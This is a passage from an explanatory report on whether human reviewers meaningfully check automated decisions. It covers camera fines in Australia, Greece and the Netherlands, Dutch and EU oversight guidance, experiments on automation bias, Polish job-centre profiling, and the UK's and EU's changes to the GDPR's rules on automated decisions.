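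The first review also makes a careful second one practical. If the two Revenue Office employees who check each case both spent a full minute on it, the 137,000 cases would take about 4,600 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs.

We can't tell from these figures how many fines were wrong. The 114,000 include fines that the state later withdrew, and the auditors did not report how many were withdrawn. Drivers who think a fine is wrong can contest it in court.

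The auditors approved of the human review but criticised the transport department for not doing the full ethical risk assessment that a state policy had required since September 2024. Auditor-General Rachel Vagg repeated the criticism to a parliamentary committee in Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). The department agreed to the recommendations and pointed out, in a letter that the Queensland Audit Office published, that the cameras were older than the policy.

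### Empty seats in Athens

In June 2026, Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* reported that cameras in Athens had flagged empty front passenger seats for seat-belt offences. The software had also mistaken dark objects for phones and missed seat belts worn over dark shirts. The article describes some of these cases as fines but also says that police officers threw out the mistaken flags, so it is unclear whether anyone was fined for an empty seat. An officer who opened the photograph should have noticed that nobody was sitting there.

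According to the leaked figures in the article, the cameras produced about 13,000 flags in April and May, of which officers reviewed 5,500 and confirmed 400. Carscoops put the approval rate at 3 percent, but this counts unreviewed flags as failures. Police rejected 3,800 speeding flags because Greece has no legal framework for fines based on average speed, so those rejections don't show how accurate the image recognition is. Officers confirmed 400 of the other 1,700 reviewed flags, or about 24 percent.

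The Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection, which oversees the police, released official figures in July in its presentation *Οδική Ασφάλεια* (Υπουργείο Προστασίας του Πολίτη, 2026). By 22 July, the fixed AI cameras had made 58,777 recordings. Officers had checked 34,292 of these and issued 4,418 fines, about 13 percent of those checked. For cameras on buses, which detect vehicles in bus lanes, the share was 67 percent. Across both systems, red lights accounted for 41 percent of confirmed violations and seat belts for 34 percent. Only 73 violations, about 1 percent, involved a phone.

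The ministry gave reasons for 21,073 rejections. In a third of them, a car had barely touched the line at a junction and had not driven across. Another 38 percent involved emergency or state vehicles, or drivers following a traffic officer's instructions. The ministry seems to have swapped its explanations for these two groups. In 22 percent, the image was unclear or taken at night. Officers can spot most of these problems if the recording shows enough of the junction. The ministry wants to prevent them by recalibrating the software, keeping a list of exempt vehicles and switching off a camera while an officer is directing traffic.

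Greek officers take five to eight minutes to process a violation, far longer than the few seconds a Dutch parking reviewer may spend. They still approved some mistaken fines. Drivers objected to about 28 percent of the fines from fixed cameras, and the police accepted about 28 percent of those objections. That would be around 350 fines, or 8 percent of the total. This share could rise, because many drivers may not have received their fine yet.

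The government had been more optimistic in the spring, when it counted 2,453 fines and 420 objections. It had accepted only 52 of the objections, mostly because of medical emergencies, and according to Carscoops, it presented the low acceptance rate as proof that the system was reliable. In January, Proto Thema's *Just one AI camera on Mesogeion Avenue issued 28,000 red-light tickets* (2026) reported that drivers would be able to dispute a violation in a video call with the traffic police. A driver could then explain, for example, that she was taking her father to hospital.

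### A Dutch driver with an empty hand

In November 2023, Tim Hansen received a €380 fine, plus €9 in administrative costs, for holding an electronic device while driving the previous month. He did not remember using his phone that day, so he looked up the photograph, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. In the photograph, he seems at first glance to be on the phone, but his hand is empty. He said he was scratching his head.

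The police camera system, Monocam, flagged the photograph, and a human reviewer confirmed the offence. Hansen, who works on image-analysis software, called it a false positive in a blog post quoted in Boing Boing's *AI screw-up results in man being fined $400 for scratching his head* (2024). He explained that a model that has to answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. That explains why Monocam flagged the photograph, but not why the reviewer, who could have looked at it more closely, confirmed the offence. The reviewer also knew what the software had been looking for, which may have made them more likely to see a phone. It is unclear how Hansen's case ended.

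Dutch police log each Monocam check. One log, Politie's *Geleidelijst MonoCam* (2024), records a check on the A2 motorway near Boxtel from 8:41 to 13:00 and names the responsible officer. Such a log makes someone answerable for the check, but it would not show Hansen how long anyone had looked at his photograph.

### Seat belts that slip for a moment

Drivers in Western Australia complain mostly about fines for offences that the photographs do show. The state's trailer cameras and the fixed cameras on the Kwinana Freeway have led to fines since 8 October 2025, as the WA Government's *Live now. Fines and demerit points apply for offences* announced. According to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026), 300,000 drivers were fined within twelve months, though this number may include speeding fines because the cameras also measure speed. New fixed cameras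 on the Mitchell Freeway were due to start leading to fines for phone and seat-belt offences on 1 December 2026, after six months in which these offences brought only warnings.

The day before, Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group called the technology "robo-debt on wheels" in 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026). Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. Taylor put the number of seat-belt fines at roughly 85,000 and said the cameras were catching thousands of passengers who handed a dummy to a baby, picked something up from the floor or briefly let the strap slide off a shoulder. *AI powered traffic cameras enforce road laws with an iron fist* (2026), published by disassociated, quotes a report by the broadcaster ABC on the case of an 11-year-old girl who had slipped one arm out of her belt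 after more than two hours on the road.

In a case like this, the reviewer correctly concludes that the strap is in the wrong place, but the photograph does not show how long it had been there. If the law makes no exception for brief lapses, even a careful reviewer has no reason to reject the flag. A police officer at the roadside could have told the girl to put her arm back.

Such cases are probably common, because most seat-belt offences involve a belt worn incorrectly. During the warning period before October 2025, the Western Australian cameras detected more than 88,000 people wearing a belt incorrectly and 26,800 wearing none. In New South Wales, incorrectly worn belts accounted for 88 percent of camera-based seat-belt fines in 2024–25, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026).

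Drivers are also fined for their passengers' seat-belt offences. Road safety minister Reece Whitby expressed some sympathy for drivers in AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, because they have to watch the road and not their passengers. The motoring organisation NRMA wants New South Wales to let drivers name an adult passenger, who would get the fine instead, but this would not help the parents of the 11-year-old.

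Car owners can also incur several fines before the first letter arrives, as some Dutch owners did, and the state waived some of the fines in such cases. A seat-belt fine starts at A$550, according to 4X4 Australia's *Heavy-handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*, so five would cost at least A$2,750.

In *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined*, Whitby defended the system by pointing out that the state had withdrawn less than 4 percent of fines, which he took as evidence that the vast majority were accurate. He added that 60 percent of people who asked for a review were successful. If all withdrawals followed a review request, fewer than 7 percent of fined drivers asked for one. As with the Dutch parking fines, the withdrawal rate leaves out wrong fines that drivers paid and includes correct ones that officials cancelled out of leniency.

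According to WhichCar, the transport department told reporters that an official assesses every image before a fine goes out, and again if the driver requests a review. The image is presumably the same both times, so most of the successful requests probably depended on the driver's explanation or a more lenient official, not on a closer look at the image. The Road Safety Commissioner is reviewing all infringements.

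### Mistakes that are not in the picture

A reviewer can notice an empty seat or an empty hand, but some mistakes can't be seen even in a perfect photograph. Switzer mentions a Western Australian driver who received almost A$20,000 in fines despite being exempt from wearing a seat belt. That would be about 36 fines at A$550 each. Each photograph would have correctly shown a driver without a belt, so more reviewers would not have caught the mistake. To keep such fines from adding up, the software would have to check a register of exemptions before anyone sent a fine, or the state would need to limit repeat fines, as some Dutch municipalities do.

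A reviewer also cannot detect a speed reading that is wrong but plausible. If a camera records 78 miles per hour for a car that was doing 68, the photograph can still be sharp and the plate readable, so the authority has to test the camera separately.

The UK may have had such a problem in November 2026. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reported that the Home Office had revoked the type approval of the HADECS3X camera, which is the official permission to use that model as evidence against drivers. The revocation suggests a problem with the device or the way it was used, which a reviewer could hardly have found in individual photographs. But it does not prove that the cameras measured speed wrongly, so this is only a likely example.

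### Do the cameras make roads safer?

Whitby said he had no doubt that the cameras had saved lives. He cited the 114,000 seat-belt offences they detected during the eight-month warning period, more than twice the number of fines issued since. This comparison is weak because the two periods may differ in length and a detection becomes a fine only after people have confirmed it. Drivers probably changed their behaviour, since a fine of A$550 is a good reason to wear a belt properly, but these numbers do not show by how much.

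In New South Wales, seat-belt fines rose by 2,357 percent in a year to 132,755, which implies about 5,400 the year before. The rise mostly reflects the introduction of the cameras and is weak evidence about safety, but it shows that police officers had been missing nearly all of these offences. In an NRMA survey, 16 percent of respondents admitted that they did not always wear their seat belt correctly.

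Greece recorded 206 fatal crashes in the first half of 2026, down from 233 a year earlier. A few cameras around Athens can hardly explain a nationwide fall of almost 12 percent, and the number had already dropped from 267 to 233 the year before. A better test of the cameras' effect would compare deaths and serious injuries on roads with cameras and on similar roads without them, before and after the first fines, but none of these governments' figures make that comparison.

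### Which law applies

The EU's rules on automated decisions do not apply when an Australian state fines drivers, but Queensland and Western Australia both have people confirm each offence. Queensland's auditors relied on a government policy that requires public bodies to assess the ethical risks of AI, a much weaker requirement than a ban on decisions made by software alone.

Greece and the Netherlands are bound by EU law, and police officers confirm the offences there, so the Law Enforcement Directive's rule for police and prosecutors probably applies. This is less certain for the Netherlands because it handles many traffic violations under administrative law, through the act that *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (Nauta and de Wilde, 2025) evaluates. If a phone fine also counts as administrative for data protection purposes, Article 22 of the GDPR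 applies instead, with the same test of meaningful human intervention. The UK has its own rules on automated decisions, which Parliament changed in 2025.

The Greek officers would probably pass that test, since they rejected most of the recordings they checked and spent minutes on each violation. Hansen's fine alone is not enough to judge the Dutch reviewers, because even a careful person who looks at thousands of photographs will occasionally mistake an empty hand for one holding a phone.

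## What makes human review real: a regulator's guidance and the experiments

Unlike the Greek police, an organisation still designing its human review has no rejected flags to point to yet. It must decide in advance what reviewers will see, how much time they will get and what happens when they disagree with the software. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) wrote *Meaningful Human Intervention* to guide these decisions. It published a draft for consultation in March 2025 and the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025).

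The guidance consists largely of questions under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP stresses that the guidance is not a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

### Something to weigh besides the score

The AP wants reviewers to consider all relevant factors, which can include facts the algorithm didn't use. It gives the example of a delivery service that handles complaints about its couriers. The algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. The reviewer reads the complaint and judges whether it is specific and serious, since a vague one might come from a customer who wants to harass the courier. This is a good design because the reviewer answers a different question from the algorithm and can't answer it just by agreeing with the algorithm. In the bus lane example, the city could give its employee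 ten seconds of video and ask whether the driver had a reason to change lanes.

Discretion is harder to define, as the AP admits. It describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The interviewer cannot put a number on her impression, so she may start to doubt it. Instructions can also limit discretion. In another example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

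A competent reviewer knows the subject and understands roughly how the algorithm reaches its results. One of the AP's questions is whether the reviewer could decide without the algorithm. In specialised fields, one person may not be able to master both the subject and the algorithm. In that case, the AP suggests a team in which the people who decide work with colleagues who know the algorithm.

### Red scores and alphabetical lists

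The part on technology is about how a screen can influence the reviewer. A risk score in red suggests that someone has committed fraud, even if the score means only that the file deserves a look. The order of information matters too. People tend to hold on to what they see first, an effect known as anchoring, so a reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" will read the rest of the file differently. The AP cites research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who found that people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score. Even an alphabetical list can do harm, because if reviewers start at the top and run out of time, people in Amsterdam get more checks than people in Zoetermeer.

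To keep reviews from becoming routine, the AP suggests replacing a general risk score with a reason, such as "risk of burglary" or "risk of vandalism", so the reviewer has something specific to check. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. A reviewer who knows some files are there by chance cannot assume that each one contains a violation.

This remedy has a drawback that the AP does not discuss. An employee would look at photographs of drivers who were not suspected of anything, and the organisation would have to keep those photographs until the employee had seen them. Western Australia's camera system could not currently do this, because it permanently deletes unflagged images.

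### Time, authority and the wrong employee

The AP considers review less meaningful if a person only checks the outcome at the end. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives a teacher several facts from which to draw a conclusion. By this standard, presenting a reviewer with a proposed fine and an approve button is a weak starting point, though the AP accepts that a thorough analysis at the end can still be meaningful.

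The regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. But it warns against daily targets and asks organisations to go through the process with reviewers to see how long they need.

Reviewers also need to know how to use their formal authority and feel safe doing so. The AP describes a manager who receives an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming. He sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has told him how to change anything in the system. Other reviewers know how to reject an outcome but fear punishment if they are wrong. The AP wants organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing honest mistakes, and to let reviewers consult colleagues or a confidential adviser.

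The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more concrete. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during a review, and a right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. With that right, a reviewer who notices that a register is down could stop all the fines instead of rejecting them one by one. The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects.

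Under the checklist, screens should also show how confident the software is in its output. This could help a reviewer decide where to look more closely, but "97% certain" next to a photograph is also the kind of anchor that worries the AP.

### Who is responsible for the reviewer?

On governance, the AP holds the organisation responsible for the outcome and advises it to involve reviewers in designing the process, because they know which facts are missing and whether the screen makes sense. It also advises training reviewers in how the algorithm works, how often it errs, and how to reject its output. It cites an Austrian case in which a court required an organisation to train and instruct its reviewers so that they would not accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

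The AP recommends that, after the launch, the organisation monitor how often reviewers reject an outcome and how many people complain. It also recommends "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. It warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm.

### What the consultation changed

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarizes comments on the draft from public bodies, companies, foundations and academics. Several respondents asked what counts as a "decision" and when it "significantly affects" someone. Others wanted more attention to AI literacy, or a way for reviewers to record disagreement with an algorithm. Some thought that software should never hand a reviewer a finished decision. Some also argued that meaningful intervention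 is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in an understandable way.

The final version kept the draft's four parts. The clearest addition seems to be AI literacy, which Digital Policy Alert lists among the requirements for reviewers. The draft had asked reviewers to understand the algorithm but had not used the term. The two legal questions remained open. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced separate work on what it means to be significantly affected.

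Respondents had also asked about the document's legal status. The AP presents the guidance as practical help, so an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring one of its suggestions. It would still need another way to show that its reviewers really decide. Digital Policy Alert overstates the guidance's force when it writes that it "mandates" clear interfaces.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

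The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

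Much of this resembles the AP's guidance, but the legal consequence is different. A real human decision takes a case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system whether or not a person takes the final decision, so adding a reviewer does not exempt an organisation from Article 14.

Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments of 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Annex III covers several of the systems in the earlier cases:

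- software that monitors workers or helps decide whether to end their contracts, such as Uber's fraud detection;
- credit scoring, such as SCHUFA's;
- software that assesses whether someone is entitled to public benefits, which probably includes tools like Amsterdam's Smart Check; and
- some police software, including profiling in criminal investigations.

Parking and traffic fines are not on the list, so scan cars and phone cameras probably fall outside Article 14. The phone cameras are harder to classify, though, because police use them. Under the preamble, software for tax authorities' administrative work should not count as high-risk law enforcement either. The systems that generate the most fines for ordinary people may therefore not have to meet the Act's oversight standard.

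### 1,411 professionals and a biased adviser

Both the AP's guidance and Article 14 assume that a well-placed person can correct the software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tests whether this holds for discrimination. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

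The researchers first had more than 500 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They used the results to train software to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

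In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, participants followed the generic version as readily as the fair one. Even when the software clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, but this was enough to change the outcome. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair version favoured neither sex, and those with the generic version favoured men. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians.

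Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of software, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by following either version completely. Germans also favoured German applicants and Italians favoured Italian ones, and the fair version did not remove this bias.

A review can therefore be real in the legal sense and still fail to prevent the harm people wanted it to prevent. Someone who departs from the advice in almost half of all cases is plainly making her own decision, so Article 22 would not apply, but the software's discrimination still affected the applicants.

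The experiment is limited as evidence about enforcement because participants chose between two people for a few euros and did not decide whether one person had broken a rule. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Reviewers of fines might well say the same. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

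### When the file gives no reason to disagree

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study of 528 people, found a much stronger influence. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the set-up. Participants picked three of five candidates for an interview, in four rounds. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round and received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions in the others. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias.

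*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice. When the AI's advice was biased, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people made simulated hiring decisions, first without AI, then with AI advice that favoured either men or women, and then without AI again. When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the advice 70 percent of the time. Only 8 of the 294 noticed the gender bias. After the AI was gone, participants who had received recommendations without explanations continued to favour the sex it had favoured. Those who had also seen what would have changed each recommendation leaned the other way instead of becoming neutral.

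The figures of 55, 70 and 90 percent measure different things in different set-ups, so they do not show that automation bias is growing. Part of the gap is probably because the candidates in the two later studies were equally or similarly qualified. The file gave participants little reason to prefer anyone, so they relied on the advice. The reviewer of the florist's van was in a similar position. By contrast, reviewers in Queensland could usually decide from the photographs, and they rejected most flags.

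The researchers in Washington also tried a remedy. HRD reports that bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. An employer could easily add such a test to its training, but the gain was modest and much of the influence remained.

Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's output. The AP suggests doing this in a few cases to check whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways to make people think first, including a delay before the advice appears. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, which is a practical problem for offices that need to retain reviewers.

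With cameras that detect phone use, the police could ask the reviewer "What is in the driver's hand?" before saying what the software detected. This might have helped Tim Hansen, the Dutch driver whose hand was empty. The question would work poorly if the software had flagged every photograph in the queue, because the reviewer would know the expected answer. The police would have to mix in unflagged photographs, as the AP suggests.

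### Polish job centres: fewer than 1 override in 100

Experiments last about an hour and have no manager present, but in Poland researchers could study employees who had worked with an algorithm for years. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that from 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The software used 24 pieces of information, some from an interview in which staff had to fit answers into fixed categories. The group determined what help someone could apply for, and people in the third group, about 30 percent of the total, were offered little in practice.

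Staff had the final say, but early statistics indicate that they changed the software's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. It seems unlikely that the software was right in all the others. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

Staff mostly lacked time, and they feared trouble with their supervisors. The AP adds that, according to their handbook, the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct profiles, "because the Ministry will check it", and said they would have to explain themselves. Nobody seems to have had to explain an approval, so accepting a bad result was safer than correcting it. An office could avoid this by asking reviewers to justify a random selection of approvals as well as rejections.

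*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. In a hypothetical case, an employee who wanted someone to qualify for training could choose a different answer from the list during the interview. The software would then assign the person to the group the employee wanted and record no override. The override rate of under 1 percent therefore understates staff influence, but it also shows how little of that influence anyone could check.

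A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This supports the AP's decision to look well beyond the individual reviewer. The Polish government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use.

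### Two offices with the same override rate

An override rate alone cannot show whether a review is real, even if a rate of 1 percent looks bad. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flags and reject 20. For simplicity, neither ever rejects a correct flag.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | 20 | 20 |
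| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong fines | 0 | 180 |
| False discovery rate | 0% | 18% |

Office A has excellent software and excellent reviewers. Office B has poor software, and its reviewers miss nine out of ten mistakes. The override rate is the same because it combines two unknowns:

override rate = share of flags that are wrong × share of wrong flags that reviewers catch

For A this is 2% × 100%, and for B it is 20% × 10%. A high rate can also mislead, because reviewers who reject flags at random would look active.

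Averages can hide further differences. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who seriously weighs up successful candidates but rubber-stamps the rejection of those the software marks red. The manager's overall record might look fine even though the rejected candidates never get a real review.

The offices can separate the two unknowns by planting errors. Each office secretly adds 50 flags that it knows to be wrong, such as old cases in which a full investigation cleared the driver, and removes them before any fine goes out. If A's reviewers reject 49 and B's reject 5, the offices have estimated catch rates of 98 and 10 percent. Office B can then estimate how many of its real flags were wrong by dividing the 20 it rejected by 10 percent, which gives 200.

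With only 50 planted cases, this estimate is rough, though the test is still enough to tell B from A. A result of 5 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate between about 4 and 21 percent, so B might have had fewer than 100 wrong flags or more than 400. With 200 planted cases and 20 rejections, the range would narrow to about 7 to 15 percent.

The offices should also plant flags that they know to be correct. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted cases must look ordinary and be rare enough that reviewers don't become more alert than usual. The EDPS lists planted anomalies as a way to keep people alert, and wants organisations to record the accuracy and speed of the response. That use is sensible, but a test that improves performance while it runs will overstate how well people do the rest of the time.

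Such a test also measures only the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. Reviewers who catch every misread plate may still fine every florist who was unloading. If the office plants ten cases of unloading and even its best reviewer approves all ten fines, the file probably lacks the information she needs, and more training won't help. ICO's *Human review* also recommends testing reviewers with misleading information and logging the reasons for each decision, the kind of evidence Uber lacked in 2023.

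### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, whose research on risk scores the AP cites, doubts that better design is enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and can rarely tell the difference. Requiring oversight therefore gives a false sense of security and legitimises algorithms that the government perhaps should not use at all.

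Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. At an event in September 2024, the AP reports, Green and the researcher Ben Wagner warned that reviewers can end up taking the blame for harm caused by a bad design or by the decision to use an algorithm at all. Human intervention is then a superficial fix for a broken process. For example, one driver received nine parking fines because the municipality had failed to store a new number plate. It would be easy to blame the people who issued the fines, although none of them could have seen the mistake in a single file.

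According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, some respondents to its consultation shared this concern. They warned that involving reviewers can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone accountable. They wanted a clearer division of responsibility, and one suggested that larger organisations appoint a senior person to answer for the whole process.

Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why one is appropriate at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve the plan. This standard would have been demanding for the Dutch municipalities, which have no published figures on how often their reviewers catch mistakes.

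Regulators have accepted much of this criticism without giving up on human review. The EDPS writes that oversight is no "silver bullet" and cannot replace sound design. After a failure, it wants organisations to look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. In its draft, the AP similarly asks whether using an algorithm is morally problematic in itself, however good the review. But these are recommendations, and an organisation that likes its system can ignore them more easily than a legal requirement to justify the system in advance.

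Others defend human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, connects oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. An experiment that counts wrong choices does not measure whether a reviewer listened to a driver or can explain the decision. That is a fair argument for the video calls that Greece promised its drivers, but it does little to justify review by someone who looks at a photograph for three seconds and never speaks to anyone.

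Green's claim about human ability also seems too general. The Queensland case suggests that reviewers can do this work when the mistake is visible and they expect the software to be wrong. The Polish staff had neither the time nor the freedom to try. These cases count against the idea that oversight must fail. But they support Green's demand for evidence, because the two systems would have looked much the same in a policy that only required a human to decide.

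The EDPS goes further in considering a system deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says nobody should use it until the risks are under control. Taken literally, this would rule out Queensland's cameras, which seems wrong because they apparently flag too much by design. A better question for such a system is how many wrong fines would go out if its reviewers caught only the same share of mistakes as they catch in a test with planted errors.

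## Changing the rule: the UK's 2025 law and the EU's proposed amendment

Article 22 prohibits most serious decisions made without human reviewers, which is one reason to employ them. The UK lifted much of that prohibition in February 2026. The European Commission has proposed a smaller change for the EU. The member states want to cut it back, and the European Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

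### Four new articles in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A writes the idea of the token human into statute by defining a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. In the EU, the same idea comes from guidelines, because Article 22 does not define "solely". A British lender whose staff send a refusal whenever a credit score is low would probably be making solely automated decisions under the Act's own wording.

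The bigger change is that the UK now generally allows such decisions. A company no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent to leave a serious decision to software, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Article 22C requires safeguards instead. The company must:

- inform the person about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention; and
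- let them contest the decision.

This change makes it less important whether human reviewers are only a token presence. Before February 2026, a British company whose reviewers merely clicked "approve" was breaking the law unless an exception applied. Its decisions would now count as automated, but they would usually be lawful if it told people so and offered them a real review, which gives it much less reason to pretend that a person decided.

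The disadvantage is that people who don't complain may never have a human look at their case. By the Dutch Data Protection Authority's estimates, only about 2 in 11 parking fines lead to an objection. If people in the UK asked for human intervention at that rate, software would make the final decision in about four out of five cases.

### Sensitive data, fraud and the police

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data. Software may make a serious decision based even partly on such data if the person explicitly consents. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and there must be a substantial public interest in using the data. If the bus lane in the earlier example were in Britain, data protection law would let software fine most drivers without a reviewer, but a decision that relied on a disability permit would have to meet the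 stricter rule.

Another restriction affects companies that look for fraud. The 2025 Act introduced a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing and detecting crime, for which a company may use personal data without first weighing its own interest against the person's. A company that relies on this list may not let software decide alone. It could rely on an ordinary legitimate interest instead, but it would then have to weigh the two interests.

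The Act also changed the separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Previously, they could make a fully automated decision with serious adverse effects only if a law required or authorised it. They may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards like those in Article 22C, and they need consent or legal authority only if the decision relies on sensitive data.

The police may withhold the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about the decision would harm an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful. This review happens automatically, whereas people who know about a decision have to ask for a human review.

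### A definition that ministers can adjust

Article 22D lets the government specify, by regulations that Parliament must approve, when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to declare that approving a batch of flags with one click is never meaningful, which would give organisations a clear answer that regulators have been reluctant to provide. But a minister could also declare that a glance at one photograph is enough. The government has an interest in a lenient definition because it runs large enforcement systems, for instance for taxes and benefits.

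The ICO consulted on draft guidance about the new articles in spring 2026, so organisations had to start applying the definition before they knew how the regulator would interpret it. The government also promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than guidance because courts have to take such a code into account.

### What the Commission proposed

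The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as amending the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates it to 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22:

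| | Article 22 today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have a "right not to be subject to" automated individual decisions | Such decisions are allowed "only where" one of three conditions holds |
| Contract | The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone |
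| Legislation | EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards | No real change |
| Consent | The person has explicitly consented | No change |

The words "only where" still forbid everything outside the list, even though the new starting point looks like a reversal. Since the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition, the new wording would not by itself legalise anything.

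The EU's proposed amendment would, however, remove the word "right". Courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that a list of permitted cases should be read more broadly. Recital 38 of the Commission's preamble would support that argument, because it describes these decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met".

The change to the contract exception has a clearer effect. The Article 29 Working Party considers full automation unnecessary if human review would be effective and less intrusive. Under the proposal, the company would no longer have to explain why a person could not decide. Under Recital 38, it should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective options, but this applies only to automated options.

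The proposal would not change paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 22, so people would keep the right to human intervention after the decision, and the stricter rule for sensitive data would remain. It would not change the Law Enforcement Directive either, although the preamble states that matching amendments should follow.

### One suspension under three rules

Suppose a car-sharing company's software suspends a customer for a week because her car recorded three emergency stops in one evening. She had braked for deer on a forest road. She is a home-care worker who uses shared cars to reach her patients, and she now pays €40 a day for taxis, or €280 for the week. The suspension probably has a similarly significant effect on her. The company suspends twelve customers a day, and an employee could check each case in ten minutes, so checking them all would take two hours a day.

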